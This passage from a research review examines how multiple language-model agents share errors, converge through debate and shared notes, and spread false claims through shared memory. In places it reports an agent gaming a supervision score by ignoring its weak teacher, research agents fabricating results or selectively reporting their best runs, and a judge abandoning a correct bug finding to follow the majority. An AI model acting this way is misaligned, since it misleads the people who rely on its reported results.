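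An average over pairs can also hide how often every model is wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions and on 6 of 200 harder ones, about 3% in each case. That is far more than the correlations between pairs would predict, though the margin of error is wide with so few questions. Adding another model of the same kind would probably not help on these questions, as with the 10% in the shared-error example.

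### Coding agents repeat an old experiment

Knight and Leveson found in the 1980s that programmers working independently still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI agents the same specification, for a program that decides from radar points and a list of geometric conditions whether to launch an interceptor missile. Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran 23 models, and each model wrote one version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

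Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. Agents from four of the five systems wrote faulty versions, in all three languages, although no agent had seen another's work.

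Voting still helped. A single version failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and majority voting within these groups cut the average to 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

That threefold gain is much smaller than the one in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a large part of it comes from one bad program. The worst version accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total across the 48 versions. The other 47 averaged about 173, so compared with a typical version, voting removed roughly a quarter of the failures.

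The published counts are consistent with 18 versions failing on the same 419 inputs because of the shared geometric mistake. Two or more of those versions would then appear in 5,406 of the groups, and the vote in those groups would be wrong on all 419 inputs. That alone would produce an average of 131 failures per group across all groups, as Ron and colleagues measured.

On this account, all three versions share the mistake in only 816 of those 5,406 groups. In the other 85%, the third version usually gives a different output, so a system that stopped to report mismatches would catch errors that the majority vote lets through. If the three agents had compared methods before writing, the third might have corrected the other two or adopted their circle.

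Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with twelve models and 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic checks. On average, the remaining programs passed every test on a problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for majority votes of three programs and 91% for votes of five.

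That gain is small partly because the starting point was already 88%, so Nogueira and colleagues also calculated the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Voting achieved 43% of that possible gain with three programs and 44% with five. When all the programs came from one model, the shares were only 27% and 24%. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or prompt style, but no combination beat the strongest model alone.

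The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different-looking failures often had one cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Test results can therefore make programs look more independent than they are.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that stronger models shared more wrong answers. But the first study measured which tests a program failed, and the second measured which wrong option a model picked. The strongest model in the first study, GPT-OSS-120B, was also much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

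### Seven judges, before and after debate

All of these models worked without seeing one another's answers. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how a panel's disagreement changed when its members began to talk. Seven models from seven companies, among them GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether 600 short programs were correct. Other models had written the programs, and Shu ran each program against a full set of tests to determine whether it was correct.

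The judges gave their first verdicts without seeing one another's. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, without names and in random order, and judged the program again. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | All seven agree (%) | Split four to three | Verdicts changed since the last round (%) | Majority right (%) |
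|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5 | 10 | – | 91.8 |
| First exchange | 95.2 | 2 | 11.8 | 92.4 |
| Second exchange | 98.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 92.4 |
| Third exchange | 99.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 92.4 |

The first exchange produced 93% of the rise in agreement. When a judge changed its verdict in that exchange, it moved towards the majority of its peers 96.3% of the time, excluding the few cases in which its peers were evenly split. Accuracy rose slightly, but the gain came from two corrected decisions and was well within the range of chance.

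In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and all seven judges agreed on 8 of them. After the third exchange, the majority was wrong on 22, and all seven agreed on every one.

Shu correctly concludes that debate erased the dissent that had flagged two-thirds of the errors, but the judges had also often disagreed on programs that the panel got right. They had split on about 60% of all 291 programs, so a random 60% would have included nearly as many of the errors. Before debate, unanimous verdicts were wrong on 8 of about 115 programs (7.0%) and split verdicts on 16 of about 176 (9.1%). After debate, unanimous verdicts were wrong on 22 of about 289 (7.6%).

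For these programs, unanimity was nearly as weak a sign of a correct verdict before the judges talked as afterwards, as in the example with shared errors. Many more verdicts were unanimous after the judges talked, which might still mislead a person who saw only the final verdicts.

### The missing half

The 291 programs are an unusually easy subset. If the software could not read a verdict in every judge's reply, Shu dropped the program from that round onwards. The number of programs fell from 600 to 323 after the first exchange, then to 300 and 291. Disagreement had been most informative on the dropped programs.

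The blind panel had split four to three on 31.1% of the 277 programs lost in the first exchange, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. Its majority had been right on 70.8% of the lost programs and 92.0% of the others. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the losses. Replies were limited to 400 tokens, so a judge that reasons at length may have run out of room before giving a verdict.

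Shu avoided the worst effect of these losses by following the same programs through every round. Unanimity began at 25.0% across all 600 programs. Comparing that figure with the 93.8% among the 323 programs that remained would have overstated the effect of the first exchange by about 13 points, because agents had agreed more often on those 323 from the start.

In the full set of 600 programs, the panel's blind votes split four to three on 98 (16%), and those programs contained about 32% of the errors. The majority was wrong on 34.7% of them, compared with 14.5% of the rest. A narrow split was therefore a warning of error, but few of those programs stayed in the experiment long enough to show how debate affected that warning.

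Shu repeated the analysis without Doubao and found a similar rise in unanimity, from 55.4% to 95.3%. This addresses the concern that one erratic judge produced the result, but does less to address the concern about missing programs. Shu writes that the losses dropped sharply without Doubao, but the six-judge analysis covers 298 programs, only seven more than the original analysis.

Two more runs of the first exchange gave unanimity of 94.0% to 95.3%. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

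### What made the judges agree

Peers may not have been responsible for most of this agreement. Shu ran the first exchange again in three other ways, each starting from the same blind verdicts:

- In a second look, each judge reconsidered the program carefully and saw nothing from its peers.
- In a labels-only version, each judge saw its peers' real verdicts without their reasoning.
- In a fake-peer version, each judge saw random verdicts with stock phrases as reasons. Each random verdict was "correct" with a probability of 82%, the same as the share of "correct" verdicts in the blind round.

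For a fair comparison, the table covers only the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges saw | All seven agree (%) | Share of full debate's increase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind round) | 43.2 | – |
| Random verdicts and stock reasons | 78.2 | 69.0 |
| No peers, only a request to look again | 83.6 | 79.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9 | 100 |

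Four-fifths of the increase came from asking the judges to reconsider. This fits the finding that GPT-4o agents changed more than a third of their answers on disputed questions when reconsidering alone. But those agents' answers diverged, while the verdicts of Shu's judges converged. The judges had only two possible verdicts, and 82% of the blind verdicts were already "correct", so reconsidering may mostly have moved doubtful judges towards that verdict.

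Showing judges their peers' reasoning as well as their verdicts raised unanimity by 4.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). Good arguments may not be the cause, since the prompts with reasoning were also longer. The excerpts stopped at 400 characters, which left little room for a careful argument.

Peers influenced which way judges moved. In the fake-peer version, 89.5% of changes went towards the majority the judge saw, although that majority was random. How often a judge changed its verdict depended largely on the model. With real peers, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao changed 26.1%. Ranked by how often they changed their verdicts, the seven judges were in almost exactly the same order when the peers were fake.

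One judge correctly found a bug but dropped its finding in the first exchange. It justified the change by citing the vote rather than the code: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents either debated or reflected alone for twelve rounds. Of the groups that initially disagreed, 94% to 99% were unanimous after debate, compared with about 36% after reflection. In Shu's experiment, 71% of the panels that initially disagreed were unanimous after the second look and 89% after debate. The amount of disagreement that survives reconsideration varies a great deal between set-ups, but debate removed more disagreement than reconsideration did in both experiments.

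*Who Convinced Whom?* also reports that when a debate began with two agents against one and ended in agreement, the group settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. That answer was the most common source of unanimous mistakes.

### When a test result can still change the vote

Shu then tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel after a debate. Software ran each program on a fixed 20% of its tests, and the pass or fail result replaced one judge's vote. Judges can accept faulty code because it looks right, whereas the tests miss only the bugs they don't trigger, so the two tend to make different errors.

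Replacing one of seven votes with a test result can change the decision only if the panel has split four to three, no matter how good the test is. If four judges call a faulty program correct and a failed test replaces one of their votes, the count becomes three to four and the program is rejected. If five judges call it correct, the majority shrinks to four and still wins.

Shu tried the swap with each judge in turn on each of the 291 programs, for 2,037 swaps per round. On the blind votes, eight swaps changed the decision, and all eight corrected it. They came from two programs on which four judges had voted wrongly, and replacing any one of those four with the test result was enough to change the decision. After each of the three exchanges, no swap changed any decision.

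The mechanism is arithmetic, so it will hold for any panel that has become nearly unanimous. But the debate removed only a small benefit. The test result rescued two of 291 programs, and the debate itself had also corrected two. Of all 600 blind votes, 98 were narrow splits, and the swap raised accuracy on those by 5.8 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 12.6.

A stronger rule would let the test result overturn the whole panel. Applied only to four-to-three splits, this rule corrected two programs before debate and made nothing worse. After debate there were no narrow splits left, so it never came into play. When it was applied to every program after debate instead, only one in three of its reversals was right. Earlier work by He and colleagues, which prompted Shu's experiment, had found the same problem when a model read a whole debate and could overrule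 the majority. Only 42.7% of the model's reversals were right, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

Agents' stated confidence cannot easily replace the lost disagreement. When Bertalanič and Fortuna asked their agents how sure they were of each answer, confidence before any communication was barely correlated with correctness (0.02 to 0.17). In more than half of the groups of ten Qwen or Ministral agents, every agent reported the same confidence. Confidence differed less between right and wrong answers under debate than when the agents revised alone. On GSM-Hard, the debating Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100, but 14.4% of their answers were right.

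## Do research agents that share notes all try the same things?

Some AI agents spend hours or days writing code and running experiments. Often several work on the same problem and keep a shared record, such as a forum, notes file or leaderboard, where each can read what the others have tried.

Sharing notes can help agents search for a better method, because they can copy each other's ideas and measure which work best. If one agent makes a program faster, a second can copy the trick and time the program to see whether it works. Copying defeats the purpose when an agent is repeating work to check a result. If one agent reports that a drug helps patients and a second reuses its code to confirm this, a bug in the code will produce the same wrong result twice.

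Agents can also be too alike when they search for ideas. If each of four agents has a 20% chance of finding a useful idea and they try different things, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If they all try the same thing, it is still 20%. But agents that share notes can also combine what they find. If four agents each discover a different change that makes a program 5% faster, an agent working alone gains 5%, while a team that combines all four changes gains 21.6%. A shared record lets agents combine their findings, but it may also lead them all to the same ideas.

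### Building on another agent's work

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested what happens when research agents stop sharing. Their system runs nine copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, three that propose experiments and six that carry them out. The agents share the best program so far, a log of all experiments, a list of dead ends and a forum where they criticise one another's proposals. The researchers removed only the forum's comment threads in one test and all sharing in another, so that each agent worked alone with private notes.

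The table shows results on four tasks. The first three are prediction problems in biology, where higher scores are better. The last is training a small language model, where lower scores are better.

| Task and measure | Full team | No comments | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that block a heart channel (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells (odds ratio) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
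| Drug binding to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Language model training (bits per byte) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full team did best on every task, but its lead over isolated agents ranged from slight to very large. On two tasks, the isolated agents beat agents that shared everything except comments. Partial sharing may be worse than none on those tasks, or the differences may be partly due to chance, since Gao and colleagues report one figure per setting with no margin of error.

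Part of the isolated agents' disadvantage comes from how the test divides the work. All settings had the same total computing time for experiments. If nine isolated agents split 50 experiments, each runs five or six and can build only on its own results, while a team can improve one program 50 times. The test therefore shows that sharing helps when experiments are scarce and each improvement makes the next one possible, but it is weaker evidence about whether the isolated agents had worse ideas.

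A comparison with one agent working alone avoids this problem, because that agent also builds on every earlier experiment. In language model training, the team reached a score of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. When both then started from the team's best program, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100. The team's first improvement changed the order of two steps inside the model, which the single agent never tried. Gao and colleagues also ran a protein task three times for each method, and the average correlation was 0.838 for the team and 0.809 for the single agent. But the team used more language model tokens, because only the computing time for experiments was equal.

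In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded how often agents used one another's work. Four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reduce the number of processor cycles a program needs. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code but could read all the others' attempts, scores and notes. In 596 attempts, the agents reached 1,103 cycles, compared with a previous best of 1,363.

About 36% of the attempts started from another agent's version of the program. These attempts set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced 66% of the records. This implies that the other attempts set a record about 5% of the time. But agents probably copied a teammate's version mostly when it was the best available, and starting from the current record makes it easier to set a new one than starting from a weaker program. So the gap between 17% and 5% exaggerates how much better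 a borrowed idea is than an agent's own.

On a second problem, packing shapes into a grid, only 12% of 67 attempts started from another agent's code. Half of those improved the score, but that is only about four attempts. Agents on this problem learned from one another mostly through notes, which they consulted in 87% of rounds.

Qu and colleagues also compared the four connected agents with the best of four separate runs. The connected agents did better on all three tasks tested, so the gain did not come only from having four attempts at each problem.

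Qu and colleagues have weaker evidence that the agents kept exploring different ideas. They extracted the words that described each agent's strategies and, for each pair of agents, divided the number of words both used by the number that either used. This overlap averaged 0.43 on the processor problem and 0.31 on the packing problem. They conclude that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique. But if two agents use equally many words, an overlap of 0.43 means that each shares 60% of its words with the other, and an overlap of 0.31 means 47%. They did not measure the overlap among isolated agents, so we can't tell from these figures whether sharing notes made the agents more or less alike.

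### Isolated agents that repeat one another

Agents working in isolation may still repeat one another's work, because they cannot see what has already been tried. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) describes ASCollab, a system in which 16 copies of GPT-4o searched cancer data for new findings. The agents had different research styles and areas of expertise. They could look up one another's specialities in a directory, invite collaborators, and read an archive of findings that had passed review by other agents. The comparison group had the same computing budget but no directory or archive.

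After 40 rounds, the researchers took the 25 highest-rated findings from each group. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, so the researchers had to remove repeats to get 25 distinct ones. The connected agents' top 25 had no duplicates. The isolated agents also concentrated on a few genes and became more similar over time, while the connected agents covered more genes. A cancer specialist rated the connected agents' findings as more novel and of higher quality, though this was one person's judgement.

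The connected agents also extended one another's findings. One agent had linked two genes to ferroptosis, a form of cell death, in kidney cancer. Another used this to propose a larger group of genes, and human researchers later independently published part of the same result.

ASCollab's rules encouraged agents to pursue different findings. The task was to produce novel findings, reviewers scored originality, and the archive showed which findings already existed, so agents gained little by repeating an accepted one. If agents were instead trying to raise a single score, the same archive could encourage them to copy the leader, since that may be the quickest way to improve.

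The isolated agents' duplicates were wasted effort in a search for new findings, but they might have helped someone check those findings. When two of these agents separately found the same gene, there was only slightly more reason to believe the result than if one had found it, because both ran the same model on the same patients.

### Four agents and one main source of data

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., October 2026) describes four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 that worked as a team for 104 hours. They had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that can only continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Each agent had eight processors for training and could choose its own data and methods. The score was the average over six tasks, including mathematics, code and logic.

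The team raised the score from about 16 to about 66, roughly the same as the score of the version the model's developer released. The team's version also matched the developer's, within the margin of error, on a second set of tasks that the agents did not know about.

Within the first hour, all four agents picked the same public collection of reasoning examples, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, as their main source of training data. The collection supplied between 76% and 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents had 447 datasets to choose from, looked at 43 and used 27. None of them ran a controlled test comparing the main collection with another.

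Sharing probably did not cause this agreement. The agents wrote no notes for one another in the first 15.8 hours, and none used a model that a teammate had trained. They read each other's files 37 times in that period, so some copying is possible. More likely, copies of the same model, given the same task, judged the same dataset to be the best. Zhou and colleagues did not run the agents in isolation, so they could not test this.

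At 15.8 hours, the operators told the agents that only the team's best model would count. The first agent copied a teammate's model 56 seconds later, and ideas spread quickly from then on. For example, Agent 3 had noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as it did in most of the tests. Training had not corrected this because the practice answers included some randomness and rarely got stuck. Agent 3 made a quarter of the practice answers without randomness, and after this change and the addition of a new set of practice problems, its model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other three agents started using some practice answers without randomness within six hours of Agent 3 first doing so, and Agent 1 reported a rise from 52.2 to 56.5.

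The agents also merged models that different teammates had trained by averaging their weights. After hour 21, every new best model contained work by several agents. Models that one agent had trained alone reached 61.7, while merged models reached 65.5. Copying worked well here because the tests scored every merged model, so the agents could drop the ones that did not help.

The team's attempts at something different failed. At hour 36, Agent 3 noted that all the team's models descended from one collection of data, and trained a new line of models on other data. The new line's scores stayed near 55, while the team's best was near 62. Merging it into the main line lowered the score on logic, so Agent 3 dropped it. The team also dropped a line trained on shorter examples because it scored lower.

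These failures may mean that the original choice was right, but each alternative got only one round of experiments, while four agents had worked on the main line for a day and a half. Agent 3's main model had scored 57.3 after its first successful round of practice, not far above the new line's 55. A team that always continues the line with the higher current score will rarely find out how much the other could have improved.

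The team's score reached 60 within the first day, but the next three days added about seven points at most. The last six points cost about $8,000 of the campaign's $11,800. During the final two days, the winning line used only merges and further training on the models' own answers, with no new training data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the clearest limit was the number of different ideas the agents tried.

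All four agents also looked carefully at the length and format of their data but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. One agent suspected that some answers were wrong and planned a filter, but never ran it. Agents with the same habits are poor at catching one another's mistakes, even if they search well together.

The best results of a search also need retesting. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours models that were lucky, and only a repeated test reveals this. When the agents retested 23 of their best models, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores for 19 of them. Across all 23, the first score was higher by 0.4 points on average.

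### Two different models and one leaderboard

The Athanor team used copies of one model, so a natural remedy is to mix models. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) analysed a search in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed programs that detect collisions in dashcam videos. The system completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days. Both agents saw the same leaderboard of the best designs and a summary of recent ones.

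Li measured the difference between the two agents' design choices on a scale from 0, when their choices have the same distribution, to about 0.69, when they have nothing in common. The difference jumped to 0.48 when the second agent began work, then fell to about 0.13 as both settled on the same main component, a video model called V-JEPA 2. By the end, 52.6% of all experiments and all of the top 100 used this component.

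This pattern is consistent with the leaderboard drawing the agents together, but the study cannot show that it did. The study had no comparison without a leaderboard, and 78% of the experiments lack a reliable record of which agent proposed them. Both agents might have chosen V-JEPA 2 independently, because it was much better than the alternatives. The best design with V-JEPA 2 scored 0.9245, and the best with a rival that works on still images scored 0.824. When Li trained 172 designs chosen at random, the top ones also used V-JEPA 2.

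If one component is clearly the best, agents should converge on it, since time spent on the others is wasted. Agreement is harmful when agents converge before they have tested the alternatives properly. The agents' instructions required some variety to prevent this. Their designs narrowed sharply after about 800 experiments, when V-JEPA 2 became dominant, but by about 1,800 experiments they were more varied than at the start. Li attributes the recovery to these instructions.

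The leaderboard was also unreliable for most of the campaign. Software faults affected about 8,975 experiments, and one fault caused designs to be tested on contaminated data. The agents did not find the faults, and people had to fix them. Both agents chose designs using the same faulty scores, so agreement between two different models did not protect against errors in their shared record.

### Different places to start

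Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a direct attempt to keep agents from all trying the same things. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The agents had a shared forum, a place to store code, and a server that scored their ideas. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up only as good as its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

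Anthropic gave each agent a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point. For example, it suggested that one use tools for examining a model's internals and that another change how much weight each training example got. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers after seven days.

When all the agents started in the same way, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, or somewhat below 0.69. The agents could read one another's findings whether they started in the same way or in different directions, so the forum did not prevent variety when their starting directions differed. Anthropic does not give a measure of how similar the agents' ideas were, and the two versions may have differed in other ways.

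The agents made far less progress when Anthropic gave them more detailed direction, telling them to propose ideas, then write a plan, then write code. Left alone, they ran small tests first and did more work only on ideas that passed. A vague suggestion seems to be enough to get copies of one model to try different things while still letting them decide how to work.

Anthropic chose a problem with a single score that a computer can calculate, but a high score didn't always mean that a method was good. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified this trick and others. The best method also worked less well outside the original task. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic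 tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system. People still have to check whether the methods that agents find do more than raise the score.

Qu and colleagues, whose CORAL agents all began with the same information, also propose giving agents different roles or private information. Zhou and colleagues expect that a team of different models might converge less than their four copies of one model did. Li's two-model search makes that expectation uncertain, since Claude and Gemini began with different designs and ended up with similar ones.

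### Contact at equal cost

Studies that compare connected and isolated agents often change more than the connection, or give the connected team more work. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) spent the same amount of money on each method. They ran each method three times on each of four automatically scored problems, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One method used a single agent, another used four isolated agents, and another used four agents that could see each other's solutions and scores before every new attempt.

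Three times during each run, the connected agents also dropped their whole conversation and all their stored solutions except the team's best one, and started again from there. This team did best on all four problems, beating the isolated agents by about 10% on average. But the isolated agents never discarded their work this way, so the result combines the effect of contact with the effect of forgetting.

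The scores before the first reset reflect only the effect of contact between agents, and they are mixed. At equal cost, the connected team led by 13% on one problem and was slightly behind on AHC014, a programming contest puzzle. Tan and colleagues then took groups that had stopped improving on AHC014 and let each either continue or forget. The table gives scores in thousands, calculated from the average gains they report.

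| Group | When progress stopped | After continuing | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 881 | 895 | 920 |
| Four isolated agents | 984 | 1,003 | 1,053 |
| Four connected agents | 952 | 965 | 1,040 |

Forgetting raised the connected agents' score by 9.2% and the isolated agents' by 7.0%, but the connected agents started lower and still finished slightly behind. The experiment shows that both groups get stuck on this puzzle. It does not show that either arrangement is better, because the margin of error on the connected agents' gain is nearly seven points.

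Tan and colleagues found that an agent's changes became smaller as its own history grew. Before the first reset, the connected agents' typical change shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and their reasoning fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. Single agents and isolated agents narrowed in the same way, so this does not depend on having teammates. Reading a long list of its own failures seems to make an agent cautious, much as reading another agent's failures might.

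After a reset, all four agents started from the same solution, yet they made more progress than before. So agents can search productively from the same program, as long as they can still make large changes to it.

Tan and colleagues also describe earlier work by Ann and colleagues, in which agents became more alike as soon as they read one another's complete solutions, while the benefit of passing on improvements grew slowly over a long run with a reliable score. Short tests may therefore show mostly the harm of sharing and long ones mostly the benefit. This could explain why the teams that worked for days gained so much from sharing, while connected agents in short debates often gained nothing.

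### Models of scientific communities

Long before research agents existed, philosophers of science asked whether researchers can share too much. Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* presents a model of this question, building on work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each scientist in the model chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. She uses whichever method she currently thinks is better and reports her results to her contacts. Everyone then updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule.

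Results from the old method give no information about the new one. If everyone gives up the new method after some unlucky results, the group will never get more evidence about it and will be stuck with the old method, even if the new one is better.

Suppose the old method works 50% of the time, and the new one works either 55% or 45% of the time. Three scientists in the group are 65% confident that the new method is better, and they are right. The others doubt it and keep using the old method. Each of the three tries the new method ten times. Every success multiplies the odds that the new method is better by 55/45, and every failure divides them by the same number. Each of the three would give up the new method after seeing four more failures than successes, because her confidence would then fall to 45%.

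If the three share their results, they all see the same 30 trials. There is about a 14% chance that these contain at least four more failures than successes, in which case all three give up. If they do not share, each sees only her own ten trials and has about a 10% chance of giving up. The chance that all three give up in that round is about one in a thousand, so at least one will almost certainly keep testing the new method.

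Zollman's simulations gave the same result over many rounds. Groups in which each scientist talked only to two neighbours settled on the better method more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone talked to everyone. Sparse communication kept some scientists working on an unpopular method until there was enough evidence to judge it. He later used research on stomach ulcers as an example. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that there was one.

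In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how widely this holds in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varying the size of the group, the number of trials and the difference between the two methods. Sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, few trials and nearly equal methods. Otherwise, fully connected groups were just as reliable, and faster. In the example above, if each of the three scientists ran 1,000 trials instead of ten, their combined results would almost never make the better method look worse, so there would be little reason to keep them apart.

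Many tasks for research agents are easy in this respect. Counting processor cycles gives the same number each time, so every agent can safely copy one good result. Athanor's scores had a margin of error of about one point, too small to explain the seven-point gap that led Agent 3 to drop its new line of work. The agents there gave up an idea because it was undeveloped. Zollman's model does not cover this case, because its methods have fixed success rates and do not improve with work. To avoid giving up such ideas too early, an agent would need to keep developing a lower-scoring one on purpose, which neither Zollman's scientists nor most of these agents do without being told to.

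Zollman's model also assumes that scientists begin with different beliefs, but copies of one language model probably begin with much the same ones. If every scientist in Zollman's model starts out doubting the new method, nobody tries it, however few people each of them talks to. Reducing communication can only preserve differences that agents already have. Similar starting beliefs would explain why Athanor's four agents agreed on their data before they had written one another any notes.

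## Can one false note mislead a whole team of research agents?

In a search, agents can score a teammate's idea before building on it, as the agents in Zhou and colleagues' study did. But many findings have no scorer. If one agent writes in a shared record that a gene is linked to a disease, its teammates must either trust the note or repeat the work.

Suppose four agents are studying that gene. The first uses a script that counts some patients twice, finds a strong link and records it. The second reads the note, takes the link as established and works on how the gene might cause the disease. The third reruns the first agent's script and gets the same number. The fourth writes a summary in which three agents support the link, though all of that support comes from one faulty script.

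Suppose the link has a 50% chance of existing, and that an analysis finds it 90% of the time if it exists and 20% of the time if it does not. One positive analysis raises the probability that the link exists to 82%, and three independent positive analyses would raise it to 99%. If three reports all depend on the first analysis, the probability stays at 82%, but anyone who counts them as independent will put it at 99%.

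*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a similar, real incident from 2026 in which a group of agents based their plans on the false belief that a scorer would read the record of their work. They had picked up this belief from a document and from one another.

Research agents often produce false results that their teammates could copy. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid experimental results. Newer models may do better, but they can still mislead in subtler ways. *Beyond fabrication* also describes a 2026 case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection briefly or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the disallowed selection. A teammate who saw only the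 best score could not have known that most of the improvement was luck.

### What gets into a shared memory

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how false claims enter a team's shared memory. Six agents worked for six rounds on invented facts, such as who heads a county board. In each round, the agents read documents and the shared memory, then proposed one-sentence claims. A rule decided which claims entered the memory, where every agent could read them from the next round. At the end, a separate agent answered a question using only the shared memory. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

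When the shared memory held one false claim and no competing true one, the final agent repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time. The prompt told it to use only the shared memory, so the result shows that later agents will rarely catch an error if they treat that memory as their only source, not that the models were gullible.

One safeguard is to accept a claim only if two sources support it. Software can merge nearly identical texts so that one source doesn't count twice, but it can miss a rewrite. If one page states that the board appointed Maro Dain as its head, and another rewrites this to state that Dain now leads the board, the wording differs enough for the software to count two sources.

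The table shows how often the final agent repeated a false claim when its second source was a copy of the first. The first four rows pool all four models, and the last two cover only Qwen and Claude.

| Rule for admitting a claim | Exact copy (%) | Reworded copy (%) | Reworded copy labelled as an official record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Let a model judge each claim | 63 | 67 | 73 |
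| Require two sources, merging similar wording | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Require an official source | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Require two sources, merging the same meaning | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Require two sources, knowing which are copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule requires knowing which sources are copies. The researchers knew this because they had written the scenarios, but a real system would not. Merging texts with the same meaning came close to that rule, but it also rejected most true claims whose second source was a reworded copy, because their evidence looked the same as that for false claims. Across all the scenarios, the rule that merged similar wording admitted 12% to 31% of false claims and only 5% to 13% of true ones.

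Knowing which sources are independent also does not show whether they are right. When two independent sources supported each claim, the rule with perfect knowledge of copying accepted 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones.

Some models repeated false claims much more than others. When the rule admitted every claim, Llama agents proposed 7.35 false claims per scenario, mostly restatements without a source, while Claude agents proposed 0.56. Claude agents still often repeated or commented on the shared memory. In 60 of the scenarios, they proposed 8.3 claims per scenario when they could read it and 2.2 when they could not, but the number of false claims stayed the same. A team's shared memory can therefore grow several times longer without containing more evidence.

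### How one statement becomes the team's view

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrowed a model of how infections spread. Let *s* be the probability that an agent currently relies on a particular false statement. An agent that relies on it drops it in the next round with probability δ. An agent that does not may pick it up from each teammate whose messages it reads, with probability β if that teammate relies on it. For agent *i*, the next round's probability is

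(1 − δ) × *sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*) × [1 − the product of (1 − β × *sⱼ*) over every teammate *j* whose messages it reads].

The product is the chance that no teammate passes the statement on. Early in a project, when few agents rely on the statement, it spreads if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ measures how densely the agents read one another. If every agent reads every other agent, ρ equals the number of agents minus one.

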